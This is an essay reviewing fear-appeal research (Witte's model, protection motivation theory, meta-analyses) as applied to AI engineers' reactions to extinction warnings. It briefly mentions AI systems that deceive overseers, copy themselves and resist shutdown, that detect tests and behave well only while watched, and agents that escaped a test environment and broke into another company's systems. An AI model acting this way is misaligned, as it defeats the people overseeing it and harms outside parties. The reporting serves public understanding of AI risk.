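# How warnings of catastrophic AI risk move engineers to protective action or denial

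## Warnings, fear and what engineers can do about AI risk

People who build artificial intelligence (AI) often hear that their work could end in catastrophe, and the warning increasingly comes from their own colleagues and employers. Some respond by doing safety research, raising concerns or asking the whole field to slow down. Others reject the warning, or accept it but carry on because they think nothing they do will matter. Psychologists have studied such divided responses since the 1950s, mostly using health messages. It is uncertain how far their findings apply to engineers. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned warnings to AI engineers and then measured their safety work.

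One such warning came in September 2026 from Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at the leading AI companies OpenAI and then Anthropic. In a post on X announcing his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He thought both companies were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) reports that his main request was to other researchers at such companies. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind, and whether they would keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or "call for different conditions".

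Replies to the warning varied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it and stayed in his job. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes his estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills all humans within a decade. Julie Steele of OpenAI's safety team wrote that the industry needed to slow down. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* also reports two rejections. The AI researcher Gary Marcus took cyberattacks and disinformation seriously but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone, while Emil Michael, the US Defense Department's technology chief, called the warning a "doom loop". Other readers presumably kept working without responding, so reporters would not have heard from them.

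### The danger and the people who build it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or harm on a comparable scale. *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (Axios, 2026) describes several routes to it. People could use AI to design biological weapons or cripple infrastructure. A system could deceive its overseers, copy itself and resist shutdown. AI could also start improving AI faster than anyone can follow, until its makers lose control of the result. Alignment means making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

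Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are personal judgements, because the event has no precedent from which to measure a rate. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates ranging from 99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to effectively zero, by Yann LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers.

"Engineers" here covers people who work in quite different places. Researchers and developers at AI companies can argue for delaying a training run or holding back a release. Academic machine-learning researchers can choose what to study but have no say over a company's schedule. Developers who build products on models that other people trained cannot retrain the model, but they decide which passwords an AI agent holds and whether a person must approve its actions. A finding about one group may not hold for another. Of the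 111 experts who answered Field's survey, about 66 percent were academics and only 16 percent worked in industry.

### What goes into a warning

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to take a recommended action. It describes the danger's severity and people's susceptibility to it, which together make up the perceived threat.

Severity is how serious the harm would be. An engineer who expects an escaped AI agent to attack other companies perceives higher severity than one who thinks it would at worst run up a computing bill. Susceptibility is how likely the harm is to occur. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) illustrates susceptibility with two versions of a breast-cancer message. Both give the rate, one woman in fourteen, but the stronger version adds that the reader runs that risk too. In a lab, the equivalent would be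 going from "models sometimes escape their test environments" to "the model your team is testing this week could escape".

The other ingredients concern the remedy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would reduce the danger. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) gives the example of a message that presents vaccination as the most effective protection against tetanus. For an engineer, the action might be an extra safety test before release, and response efficacy would then be the belief that the test can catch a dangerous model. Engineers have some reason to doubt that it can. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models can now detect when someone is testing them. A model that detects a test may behave well only while the test lasts.

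Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out the action. An engineer may be sure that the test would work but lack the skill to write it, the computing time to run it or the authority to delay a release.

Collective efficacy is the belief that a group can carry out an action together and that the action would work. It matters more for AI than for most of the dangers psychologists have studied. A tetanus vaccine protects the person who gets it even if nobody else does, but an engineer's precautions don't protect her from catastrophe if another company trains the dangerous system. That is the reasoning behind joint moves such as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,171 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing the whole field. It also explains the force of US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's reply, in the week of Coxon's post, that America cannot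 pause because China will not.

Coxon's post conveyed a serious threat but offered little efficacy information. Forlini complained that it named no project to shut down, no law to pass and no executive who should step down, and expected it to produce more anxiety than change. Coxon's call for different conditions was a vague recommendation, and the post gave researchers little reason to think it would succeed. Hubinger's reply may have lowered readers' sense of efficacy further, since he added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A researcher thinking of moving into alignment could take that as a call for help or as news that the work is failing. Bigsby and Albarracín classify statements that cast doubt on a remedy as negative efficacy information, separate from messages that leave the remedy out.

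### What an engineer may do next

Protective action is anything an engineer does to lower the risk from AI. These actions range roughly from private ones that require little personal sacrifice to public ones that require a lot, though the actual sacrifice depends on the employer.

| Protective action | Example | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Reads the technical case for and against the danger | An evening |
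| Stricter practice | Adds a test, or cuts an agent's access to company systems | Some delay |
| Safety research | Moves from improving a model's abilities to work on alignment | A change of career path |
| Internal report | Takes a concern to a manager or safety team | Friction at work |
| Refusal | Declines to work on a particular training run | Standing, perhaps the job |
| Joint statement | Signs a public call for limits | Exposure, shared with other signatories |
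| Public resignation | Leaves and explains why | Salary, shares, future employment |

Coxon's action belongs in the last row. Mills reported that Coxon left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. Giving up shares in this way is good evidence that a person is sincere, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

Resigning is not necessarily more protective than staying. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* presents Coxon and Hubinger as accepting the same danger but disagreeing about whether to keep working despite it. Hubinger's decision to stay lowers the risk if his research helps control the systems Anthropic builds. An engineer who stays for similar reasons but does nothing about safety has taken no protective action, and one who leaves without a word may be avoiding an unpleasant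 subject.

The responses that do not reduce risk are dismissal, fatalism and avoidance. Dismissal means judging the danger unreal or too small to act on. Fatalism means accepting that the danger is real but believing that nothing one does will change the outcome. At work, people express this as "it's happening anyway". Avoidance means keeping the subject out of mind, for instance by skipping the safety talk or muting the channel where colleagues discuss it. Psychologists call trying to reduce the danger "danger control" and trying to reduce one's own fear "fear control".

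Dillard, Meczkowski and Yang (2018), in *Defensive Reactions to Threatening Health Messages*, tested whether these reactions could be combined into one score for resistance, using surveys of 849 people about Ebola and 311 people about indoor tanning. The reactions tended to occur together, but they were not a single phenomenon. A warning about AI could therefore stop engineers from dismissing the danger but make them fatalistic, and a researcher who asked only whether they now believed in the danger would count that as a success.

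### Defensive denial and reasoned disagreement

Engineers may dismiss a warning out of defensive denial, because accepting it would be distressing or against their interests, or out of reasoned disagreement, because they find the evidence unconvincing. An engineer who dismisses a warning may be right, so dismissal alone does not show defensive denial.

Dillard and colleagues ran into this difficulty during the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Dallas. They define denial as an unrealistically low estimate of a risk, and they left it out of their Ebola survey partly because respondents who saw virtually no chance of catching the disease were right. But they kept statements such as "people are overreacting to the Ebola issue", which a well-informed person might also have agreed with. Their tanning survey counted looking for flaws in the case against tanning as a defensive reaction, which is reasonable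 where the medical evidence is strong. There is no accepted figure for the risk of human extinction from AI, so it is hard to show that someone's estimate is too low, and looking for flaws in the argument is part of a researcher's job.

Two critics of Coxon's warning show how hard it can be to tell reasoned disagreement from denial. One is Nathan Lambert, who builds models and writes the newsletter Interconnects. He considers complete extinction too improbable to be worth discussing, for technical reasons. He argues that today's models are superhuman at some tasks and weak at others, and that human bottlenecks will slow any attempt to have AI improve itself. He also takes AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure seriously and criticises the labs for watching their models too loosely. This looks like reasoned disagreement. But Lambert also describes lab employees as working with "a religious energy",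 and he has a personal stake, since he supports open models and feels exposed to a severe official reaction that could restrict them.

The computer scientist Cal Newport argues more angrily in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that the real hazard comes from a narrow class of AI agents that have hacking tools, few safety checks and days without supervision. Newport attacks the companies' motives, guessing that they build such agents out of a quasi-religious belief in technological salvation. Although Newport doubts that these agents can become superintelligent on their own, he still wants the companies to stop building them. Whether people accept the extinction claim doesn't settle whether they will press for limits.

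Two signs help to distinguish defensiveness from disagreement. The first is whether the critic engages with the argument, by stating it in a form its supporters would accept and naming the step that fails. This is useful but weak evidence, because clever people can find arguments for conclusions they hold for other reasons. The second is whether the critic's beliefs change with the evidence. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An engineer who had thought such an escape impossible should have become at least a little more worried about loss of control. One who moved straight to a new reason for the old conclusion may have been reacting defensively. Likewise, people who are worried about AI should lower their estimates of the risk if the failures they predict do not happen.

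The most telling sign of denial is that engineers reject a warning more often when they would lose more by acting on it. A correlation alone would not show that the potential loss causes the rejection. Engineers who build the most powerful models have the most to lose from a slowdown, but they may also know more than outsiders, and colleagues who believed the warning may already have left. A better test would give all the engineers the same case for the danger, then tell a random half that the remedy is a routine audit and the other half that it is the end of their own project. What they would lose has no bearing on the size of the danger, so if the second half rate the danger lower, something other than the evidence is influencing them.

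Some engineers may also simply be unfamiliar with the argument. In Field's survey, a third of the experts had at most heard of the alignment problem, and the people least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Unfamiliarity may cause the lack of concern, or people who aren't concerned may not read about safety. In either case, engineers who have never encountered the argument are not refuting it or defending themselves against it.

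Accepting a warning deserves as much scrutiny as denying it. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's post, which passed 100 million views within days, with a nearly identical 2024 post by the safety researcher Jan Leike, which drew 6.1 million. Lichtenberg points to the availability cascade, in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread true claims as easily as false ones, so believing a warning because everyone is discussing it is not the same as weighing the evidence.

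### How large an effect is

Experimenters usually summarise the impact of a warning as an effect size, d. They take the average score of the group that received the warning, subtract the average of a comparison group, and divide by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose engineers rate their intention to run extra safety tests from 1 to 7, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the warned group averages 4.45 and the other group 4.0, then d = 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3. That is realistic for a fear appeal, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average d of 0.29 across 248 samples.

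At d = 0.3, a random person from the warned group scores above a random person from the other group about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. This assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal spread. The difference between two random people's scores then has √2 times the spread of individual scores, so the chance is Φ(0.3/√2) ≈ 0.58, where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

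Many protective actions are yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an engineer reports a concern. For such outcomes, Bigsby and Albarracín convert results to d by dividing the natural logarithm of the odds ratio by 1.81. By this formula, d = 0.3 corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7. If 20 percent of engineers would report a concern without a warning, a warning with that effect would raise the share to about 30 percent. For a rare act that demands more sacrifice, which 2 percent would take without a warning, the same effect would raise the share to about 3.4 percent, or 14 more engineers in every thousand.

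## Theories of why people act on a threat or defend against it

People can react quite differently to the same warning even when the average effect is d = 0.3, and psychologists have proposed several theories of why some people act and others don't. The theories' predictions differ most for someone who is badly frightened and sees no good remedy, which may well describe an engineer who believes the warnings about AI.

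### When fear is too strong

The idea that frightening people can backfire goes back to an experiment on dental hygiene education. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) divided 200 Connecticut high-school students into a control group and three groups that each heard a different version of a 15-minute talk. All the versions gave the same facts and advice. The strongest dwelt on pain, disease and bodily damage, the middle one described those dangers more factually, and the mildest rarely mentioned them.

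Students learned the facts equally well from all three. A week later, those who heard the mildest version were following the advice most, while those who heard the strongest showed no significant change in dental habits. The latter group found the talk more interesting than the others did, but also complained about it more. Janis and Feshbach proposed that when a message arouses fear that its advice doesn't relieve, people become motivated to ignore or play down the danger. *Appeal to fear in health care* (Simpson, 2017) lists the defensive reactions they identified: turning one's thoughts away from the topic, attacking the communicator, and avoiding the message by forgetting it or denying its importance. If they were right, a team could learn the facts about AI risk from a terrifying briefing and still not change how it works.

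Other experiments soon found the opposite. *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* describes an experiment by the psychologist Howard Leventhal and his colleagues in which a very frightening message persuaded more Yale seniors to get free tetanus shots than a more moderate one did. The results may differ because a tetanus shot is a single act with a reliable effect, whereas dental care is a daily chore.

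In 1967, Janis tried to reconcile such findings by proposing an upside-down-U curve, in which persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls. Boster and Mongeau (1984) set out his reasoning in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*. People who feel little fear dismiss the danger with general reassurances. Moderate fear makes them alert and ready to consider safety measures. Intense fear leaves them so preoccupied that they turn to denial. The dental results fit this curve only if even the middle version of the talk aroused enough fear to pass the peak.

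The inverted U is hard to disprove because its peak can move. Janis and Leventhal allowed it to vary with the content of the message, the situation and the listener's personality, so almost any single result fits some version of the curve. Tannenbaum and colleagues point out that a fair test needs at least three levels of fear within one study, because one experimenter's "moderate" may be another's "low". When they pooled studies of that kind, strong messages did no worse than moderate ones.

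Boster and Mongeau also show why it is hard to learn from a warning that fails. If a message works only by arousing fear, its correlation with people's attitudes is the product of two others:

r(message, attitude) = r(message, fear) × r(fear, attitude)

Suppose a message correlates with fear at 0.5, and fear correlates with attitudes at 0.3. If the message affects attitudes only through fear, it correlates with them at just 0.15. A result near zero could mean that the message frightened nobody, or that it frightened people without persuading them. Experimenters have to measure fear to know which, and only 71 of the 248 samples that Tannenbaum and colleagues collected included such a measure.

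### Two responses at once

In 1970 Leventhal proposed that a warning sets off two parallel processes, danger control and fear control. Boster and Mongeau write that in danger control, people treat the threat as a problem and look around them for information about how to solve it. In fear control, people attend to their own feelings and try to calm them.

An engineer who reads that AI agents have escaped their test environments might check which passwords her agent has and, the same afternoon, mute the channel where colleagues discuss the escapes. Muting it would interfere with danger control, because she would miss any fixes colleagues post there.

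Leventhal expected stronger warnings to be more persuasive overall, but he did not specify when one process would outweigh the other. The psychologist Ronald Rogers objected that this made the theory hard to test. Boster and Mongeau called it unfalsifiable because it allows every possible outcome of an experiment. If half of a lab's engineers act on a warning and half avoid the subject, Leventhal's theory can describe both responses afterwards but could not have predicted which engineers would do which.

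### What acting costs and what carrying on pays

Rogers offered something more definite in 1975, in *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change*. He argued that a warning motivates people through three beliefs, about the danger's severity, its probability if they do nothing, and response efficacy. He called the result protection motivation, and it amounts to an intention to protect oneself. In this first version the beliefs multiply:

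motivation = severity × probability × response efficacy

Rogers's formula multiplies severity, probability and efficacy to give motivation. With invented values of 0.9 for severity, 0.5 for probability and 0.4 for efficacy, each on a scale from 0 to 1, motivation is 0.18. Raising the probability to 0.8 increases motivation to about 0.29. If efficacy is zero, motivation is zero however alarming the rest of the message is, so under this formula a warning without a remedy is useless but not harmful.

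In a later experiment, reported in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, Maddux and Rogers (1983) gave 153 undergraduate smokers made-up essays that differed in how they described the likelihood and seriousness of illness, the benefit of quitting and the reader's ability to control smoking. Smokers intended more strongly to quit when the essay described illness as likely and when it described quitting as effective. The results also supported adding self-efficacy, people's belief in their own ability to act, as a fourth component of protection motivation theory.

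The revised theory has people make two appraisals, and it includes what they stand to lose. Balla and Hagger (2024), in *Protection motivation theory and health behaviour*, describe the parts, which fit together roughly like this:

threat appraisal = severity + susceptibility − rewards of carrying on

coping appraisal = response efficacy + self-efficacy − response costs

An engineer's rewards for carrying on include salary, shares, the pleasure of making a model work and perhaps a belief that it will cure diseases. Response costs are what the protective action demands, such as a delayed release or a quarrel with a manager. Together, these rewards and costs explain how an engineer can accept the danger, trust the remedy, know how to carry it out and still do nothing, without being in denial or fatalistic. She finds that acting demands too much of her, and a more frightening briefing would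 not change those demands. Permission to delay a release without a penalty might help more. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Protection Motivation Theory* reports that, in health research, people were readier to protect themselves when response costs and the rewards of carrying on were lower.

Rogers's theory also includes avoidance, distraction and denial, which it calls maladaptive coping. Balla and Hagger found that few studies measure it, so the research gives a fair idea of what makes people intend to act but a much weaker one of what people do when they don't.

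### Witte's model, step by step

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, thought that theories like Rogers's had neglected fear itself. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) combined the beliefs about threat and efficacy in Rogers's theory with Leventhal's two processes to form the extended parallel process model. It remains the predominant framework for research on health warnings, according to *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*. Its main advance on Leventhal is a rule for predicting which process dominates.

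People first judge the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant to them, they don't go on to consider the remedy, however good it is. *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (Witte, 1995) gives the example of radon, a gas that seeps from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 US health authorities announced that 80 million households should test for it. The test was cheap and simple, but most people thought their own homes had less radon than average, and few responded. An engineer who thinks that only other companies build dangerous AI would also dismiss the warning before considering a remedy.

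If the threat seems serious and likely, people consider whether they can avert it. Those who believe that the remedy works and that they can carry it out enter danger control. They make plans and act on them, and a greater threat makes them try harder.

People who see a grave threat and no way to avert it become more afraid and try to control their fear instead of the danger. Witte lists three forms of this fear control: people avoid thinking about the danger, dismiss the message as exaggerated, or feel manipulated and turn on whoever delivered it. The level of threat thus determines how strongly people respond, but whether they respond to the danger or to their fear depends on efficacy.

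When a message contains no information about efficacy, people rely on what they already believe about it. Coxon's post could therefore have motivated an engineer who already had a safety project in mind and discouraged one who already thought the race couldn't be stopped.

Reassurance can fail for a similar reason. After the Chernobyl disaster, European governments addressed the threat by telling people that their own reactors were safe, but people mostly wanted to hear about efficacy. Witte cites a poll taken near two French nuclear power stations, in which 11 percent of people wanted information about the risk of an accident, another 40 percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect them if one happened, and 43 percent asked about preventing accidents and the effects of radiation.

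### The tipping point and how to score it

The tipping point, which Witte calls the critical point, is where perceived threat begins to exceed perceived efficacy. People with very high perceived efficacy never reach it, while those with very low perceived efficacy reach it as soon as they notice the threat. People in between accept more of a message's advice as the threat grows, until the danger seems too great for them to do anything about and they give up. Their responses follow the inverted U that Janis described, so in Witte's model Janis's curve is a special case that holds at moderate efficacy.

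To find out which side of the point a person is on, Witte proposed a diagnostic score:

D = z(efficacy) − z(threat)

Each z is a standardised score, the person's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. A positive D predicts danger control and a negative D predicts fear control.

The engineers and scores in this example are invented. Mara runs the tests that a model must pass before release. Jonas makes training code run faster and has no say over releases. Both complete Witte's usual questionnaire. *Knowledge, risk perception and uptake of COVID-19 vaccination among internally displaced persons* describes it as twelve statements, three for each of the four beliefs, with answers from 1 to 7. Their colleagues average 5 on threat and 4 on efficacy, with a standard deviation of 1 for each.

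| | Mara | Jonas |
|---|---|---|
| Six answers on threat | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5 | 7, 7, 6, 6, 5, 5 |
| Average threat | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Six answers on efficacy | 5, 6, 5, 6, 6, 5 | 3, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2 |
| Average efficacy | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| z(threat) | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| z(efficacy) | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| D | +0.5 | −2.5 |

The model predicts that Mara will try to reduce the danger and Jonas will try to reduce his fear, although they are equally worried. Witte advises leaving the threat out of any further messages to people like Jonas and talking only about what they can do.

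Standardising the scores makes a person's diagnosis depend on who else answers. If Mara moved to a team whose average efficacy was 5.5, her D would fall to −1.0 and she would count as being in fear control, even though her beliefs had not changed. The average D within any group is zero, so about half the people tend to fall on each side of it. In Witte's two trials, the students split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.

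Witte's worked examples avoid this problem by subtracting the raw total for threat from the raw total for efficacy. Mara's totals are 33 for efficacy and 36 for threat, so her score is −3, which puts her in fear control, the opposite of what her standardised score indicates. But this method treats a 5 on a question about danger as equal to a 5 on a question about ability, and no one has shown that they are equal.

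### How well the model predicts

Witte tested the score on students who had read a message about AIDS and condoms, and described the results as preliminary. In the larger trial, with 146 students, those with positive scores had more favourable attitudes to condoms than the rest (5.59 against 5.08 on average). The two groups' intentions were almost identical (5.68 and 5.64), and their behaviour six weeks later did not differ significantly.

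Contrary to the prediction, students with positive scores were somewhat more inclined to call the message exaggerated, though the difference could have been due to chance. Witte suggested that people who are already protecting themselves may see no need for another warning. The same could be true of a safety researcher who finds a dramatic post about extinction tiresome. Complaints about a message are therefore poor evidence of denial. Asking people directly whether they are in denial is no better because, as Witte notes, people who are avoiding a threat do not know that they are.

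*Using the risk behaviour diagnosis scale to understand Australian Aboriginal smoking* (Gould, Watt and colleagues, 2014) tested the score on 121 smokers, a harder test because they had a real habit to break. The score, calculated from raw totals, was negative for 84 percent of them, which should have meant fear control and little interest in quitting. Yet 62 percent of that group had a high intention to quit. Sorting the smokers by whether threat and efficacy were each high or low predicted intention better. The 54 who were high on both were significantly more likely to intend to quit, as Witte's model predicts.

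However, smokers who reported high threat and low efficacy did not show the raised level of denial and avoidance that the model predicts. That level appeared among the 19 who were low on both threat and efficacy, 15 of whom scored high on fear control. Gould and colleagues suggest that the threat was still large enough to trigger a defence. Successful denial may also have lowered the threat these smokers reported. A one-time survey, whether of smokers or AI engineers, can't distinguish people who have talked themselves out of a danger from people who never felt it.

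Lucy Popova, a communication researcher, reviewed the evidence for Witte's model in 2012 and found that its concepts were well developed but that researchers measured some of them inconsistently. They had never explicitly tested a few of its twelve propositions, and none of the twelve had unequivocal support. She also questioned the model's treatment of time and thresholds and its neglect of the audience's existing state. Witte expected the threshold to vary with the topic, the population and the individual, which gives the model some of the flexibility that weakened the inverted U. The model can explain why Jonas gave up, but it can't predict how much more frightening a warning would have to be for Mara to give up too.

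Popova had a separate objection to the diagnostic score, which Gould and colleagues repeat. Because the score is a difference between two numbers, it does not show whether both are high or both are low. An engineer with a z of −1.0 on threat and −0.5 on efficacy has the same D as Mara, +0.5, but under the first step of Witte's model, he will ignore the warning.

Later studies have supported the model's predictions about danger control, or acting on the threat, more than its predictions about defensive responses. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy*, surveyed 164 students twice about social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic and found support for all their hypotheses about danger control. The model also leaves out the practical barriers that Rogers would count as costs. *An extension of the extended parallel process model* added these barriers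 to an online experiment about exercise and found that messages addressing a barrier raised people's self-efficacy. Leaving barriers out is a serious omission for engineers, whose obstacles are often a deadline or a manager.

### Defensive people who embrace a remedy

In Witte's model, defensiveness hinders action. Natascha de Hoog, Wolfgang Stroebe and John de Wit, who tested their stage model in a 2007 review, think defensiveness can also produce action. In their account, people who feel vulnerable to a serious danger look for flaws in the evidence for it. If they can't find any, they want the recommended remedy to work because it offers a way to feel safe, so they judge it too favorably.

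In this way, an engineer who has reluctantly accepted that her model might be dangerous could welcome a safety test without asking whether it can catch a model that behaves well only when observed. She would have taken protective action, which would count as a success in a survey, but the risk might be no lower.

The stage model, as Tannenbaum and colleagues summarise it, also holds that a threat's severity changes people's attitudes, while their susceptibility to it changes their intentions and behaviour. If so, a talk about human extinction would lead engineers to agree that safety is important, but only a warning about their own model would change their plans. De Hoog and colleagues found mixed support for this distinction in their own review, since messages about severity also affected intentions and behaviour.

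### Reminders of death

Terror management theory holds that people control the anxiety of knowing they will die by feeling that they are valuable members of a meaningful world, so a reminder of death makes them protect whatever gives them self-esteem. Mentioning death should therefore make a warning more persuasive if the recommended action would raise a person's self-esteem, and less persuasive if the action means giving up something the person is proud of.

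Hunt and Shehryar (2022) compared this theory with Witte's in *An empirical comparison of the Extended Parallel Process Model*. They tested warnings that threatened arrest, serious injury or death among people who reported the same level of fear. Witte's model predicted the responses to threats of arrest and injury. When the threat was death, the importance of the criticised behaviour to people's sense of themselves predicted their responses better than Witte's model did.

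Warnings about AI catastrophe are about mass death, and they often reach people who regard building AI as the best work of their lives. Terror management theory predicts that those proudest of this work will defend it hardest, even if they are no more frightened than their colleagues. But an engineer who prides herself on never shipping anything unsafe should respond to the same reminder of death by becoming stricter about safety. Applying the theory to engineers is still speculative, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for its predictions when they pooled health studies.

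Most of these theories were developed to explain how people respond to dangers to themselves, like cancer or tooth decay, but an AI engineer also risks harming strangers. Hayashi, Foreman and colleagues (2019) tested a warning about harming others in *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving*. Students watched either a car commercial or a one-minute film in which a texting driver crashes into a car with children in it. Among the 100 students included in the analysis, those who saw the crash expected to feel more regret if they texted while driving, and they intended to do it less. Nobody saw a film about the driver's own death, so the experiment can't show whether regret works better than fear. It does suggest that a warning can change people's intentions by making them think about being responsible for harm. This may work less well on engineers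 who are sure that someone else would build the same system.

### Is fatalism a defence?

Witte's model treats people who believe they can do nothing to avert a danger as likely to become defensive. The model calls this belief low efficacy. People bring it with them to a warning, and it may be correct. An engineer who thinks her resignation will not slow AI development is quite possibly right, whereas a smoker who thinks it is too late to quit is usually wrong, and a doctor can tell her so.

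Witte's questionnaire is poorly suited here because its questions are mainly about what one person can do. An engineer may be right that she cannot slow the AI race alone, but her answers would not measure collective efficacy, the belief that a group can succeed by acting together.

Even a realistic fatalist can mistake a small effect for no effect. If reporting a concern would reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people by one in a billion, the report would almost certainly change nothing, but on average it would save eight lives. An engineer might reasonably distrust such tiny probabilities or decide that the personal sacrifice is too great, but neither objection is the same as claiming that nothing can help.

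How people handle smaller problems can help show whether their fatalism is an accurate judgment or a defence. In Gould and colleagues' survey, smokers who felt threatened but doubted that they could quit were still more likely to ban smoking at home. They had given up on quitting, at least for the time being, but took a step they could manage. An engineer whose fatalism is accurate should behave similarly. She may refuse to sign a petition that she thinks is futile but still restrict what her own AI agent can do. If she also drops easy precautions that plainly work and no longer wants to hear about the subject, her fatalism is more likely to be a defence.

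If an engineer underestimates her influence, a warning should give her accurate information about what she can do, as Witte recommends. An engineer who has judged her influence correctly needs a remedy that does not exist yet, such as an agreement between companies or the authority to delay a release. It would be false to tell her that she can already prevent a catastrophe, even though it might calm her.

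## What the meta-analyses of fear appeals found

Witte's model predicts that frightening people without offering a remedy makes them defensive. One experiment with a few dozen students and a leaflet can't show whether this is true, so reviewers pool many such experiments in a meta-analysis. They decide which experiments qualify, convert each result to an effect size d, and average the effect sizes, giving more weight to the more precise results. They can then compare groups of experiments, such as those whose messages did and didn't describe a remedy.

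Reviewers have been pooling experiments on fear appeals since the 1980s, and most have found that warnings move people somewhat in the recommended direction. They disagree about how warnings affect people who feel threatened and see nothing they can do.

### The average effect

Tannenbaum and colleagues considered 430 reports and kept 127, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They included only experiments that gave one group a frightening message, gave another group a milder warning, a neutral message or nothing, and then measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The average d was 0.29 (95 percent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35).

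The messages had a much larger effect on fear than on attitudes, intentions or behaviour. In the 71 samples that measured fear, the average effect on it was d = 1.00. Carey, McDermott and Sarma (2013), in *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, pooled 13 experiments and found a correlation of 0.64 between receiving a threatening message and feeling afraid, equivalent to a d of about 1.7. Yet the 27 driving-safety samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection had an average effect of only d = 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with an interval that included zero. A briefing that visibly frightens engineers may therefore change very little about how they work.

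An average of 0.29 also covers widely differing results. Tannenbaum and colleagues attribute about 85 percent of the variation between samples to real differences rather than chance. Their published figures allow a rough estimate of how far the true effects spread around the average:

standard error of the average ≈ 0.065 / 1.96 ≈ 0.033

total spread of results ≈ 0.033 × √248 ≈ 0.52

spread of true effects ≈ 0.52 × √0.85 ≈ 0.48

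If the true effects follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.29 and a standard deviation of 0.48, about 27 percent of them are below zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues conclude that there are no identified circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, but their conclusion is about averages for the categories they examined, and particular combinations of message and audience may still do harm. Bigsby and Albarracín attribute only 23 percent of the variation to real differences, although all but 15 of their 158 comparisons came from the same collection. Their result probably differs because they calculated the variation differently or because they left out attitudes.

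Tannenbaum and colleagues also compared the average effects of different kinds of message:

| Kind of message | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| Has no efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |
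| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses both | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |

These comparisons are correlational, even though each sample comes from an experiment. People get a vaccination once and exercise repeatedly, but the two behaviors also differ in effort, pleasure and how soon they bring benefits. If repetition does explain the difference, a warning should more easily persuade an engineer to remove an AI agent's access to a payment system, which takes one afternoon, than to review the agent's logs every morning.

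The findings on severity are relevant to extinction warnings, which mostly stress how bad the outcome would be. Messages that stressed only severity changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was uncertain, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.42. When messages also stressed susceptibility, the interval for behaviour was 0.24 to 0.63.

The effect of making an already frightening message more frightening is less clear. Only 21 samples compared high with moderate fear within the same study, and the average difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24, which is compatible with either a modest gain or a modest loss. All these comparisons were between different people. Bigsby and Albarracín point to studies by Meczkowski, Dillard and Shen (2016) and Shen (2017) that examined changes within the same person and found a curved relation between fear and persuasion. Janis's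 inverted U, which fared badly in comparisons between groups, may therefore describe something that happens within individuals.

### What a remedy adds

Kim Witte and Mike Allen tested the central prediction of Witte's model in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000). They found that behaviour changed most when a strong warning came with a high-efficacy message. Strong warnings with low-efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses, such as avoidance and resistance to the message. Both results favour the model, but Bigsby and Albarracín identify two weaknesses in the analysis. Witte and Allen used an ordinary analysis of variance for this comparison instead of one designed for pooled studies. They also counted a message as high in efficacy if it contained either response efficacy or self-efficacy, so the results don't show which of the two helped.

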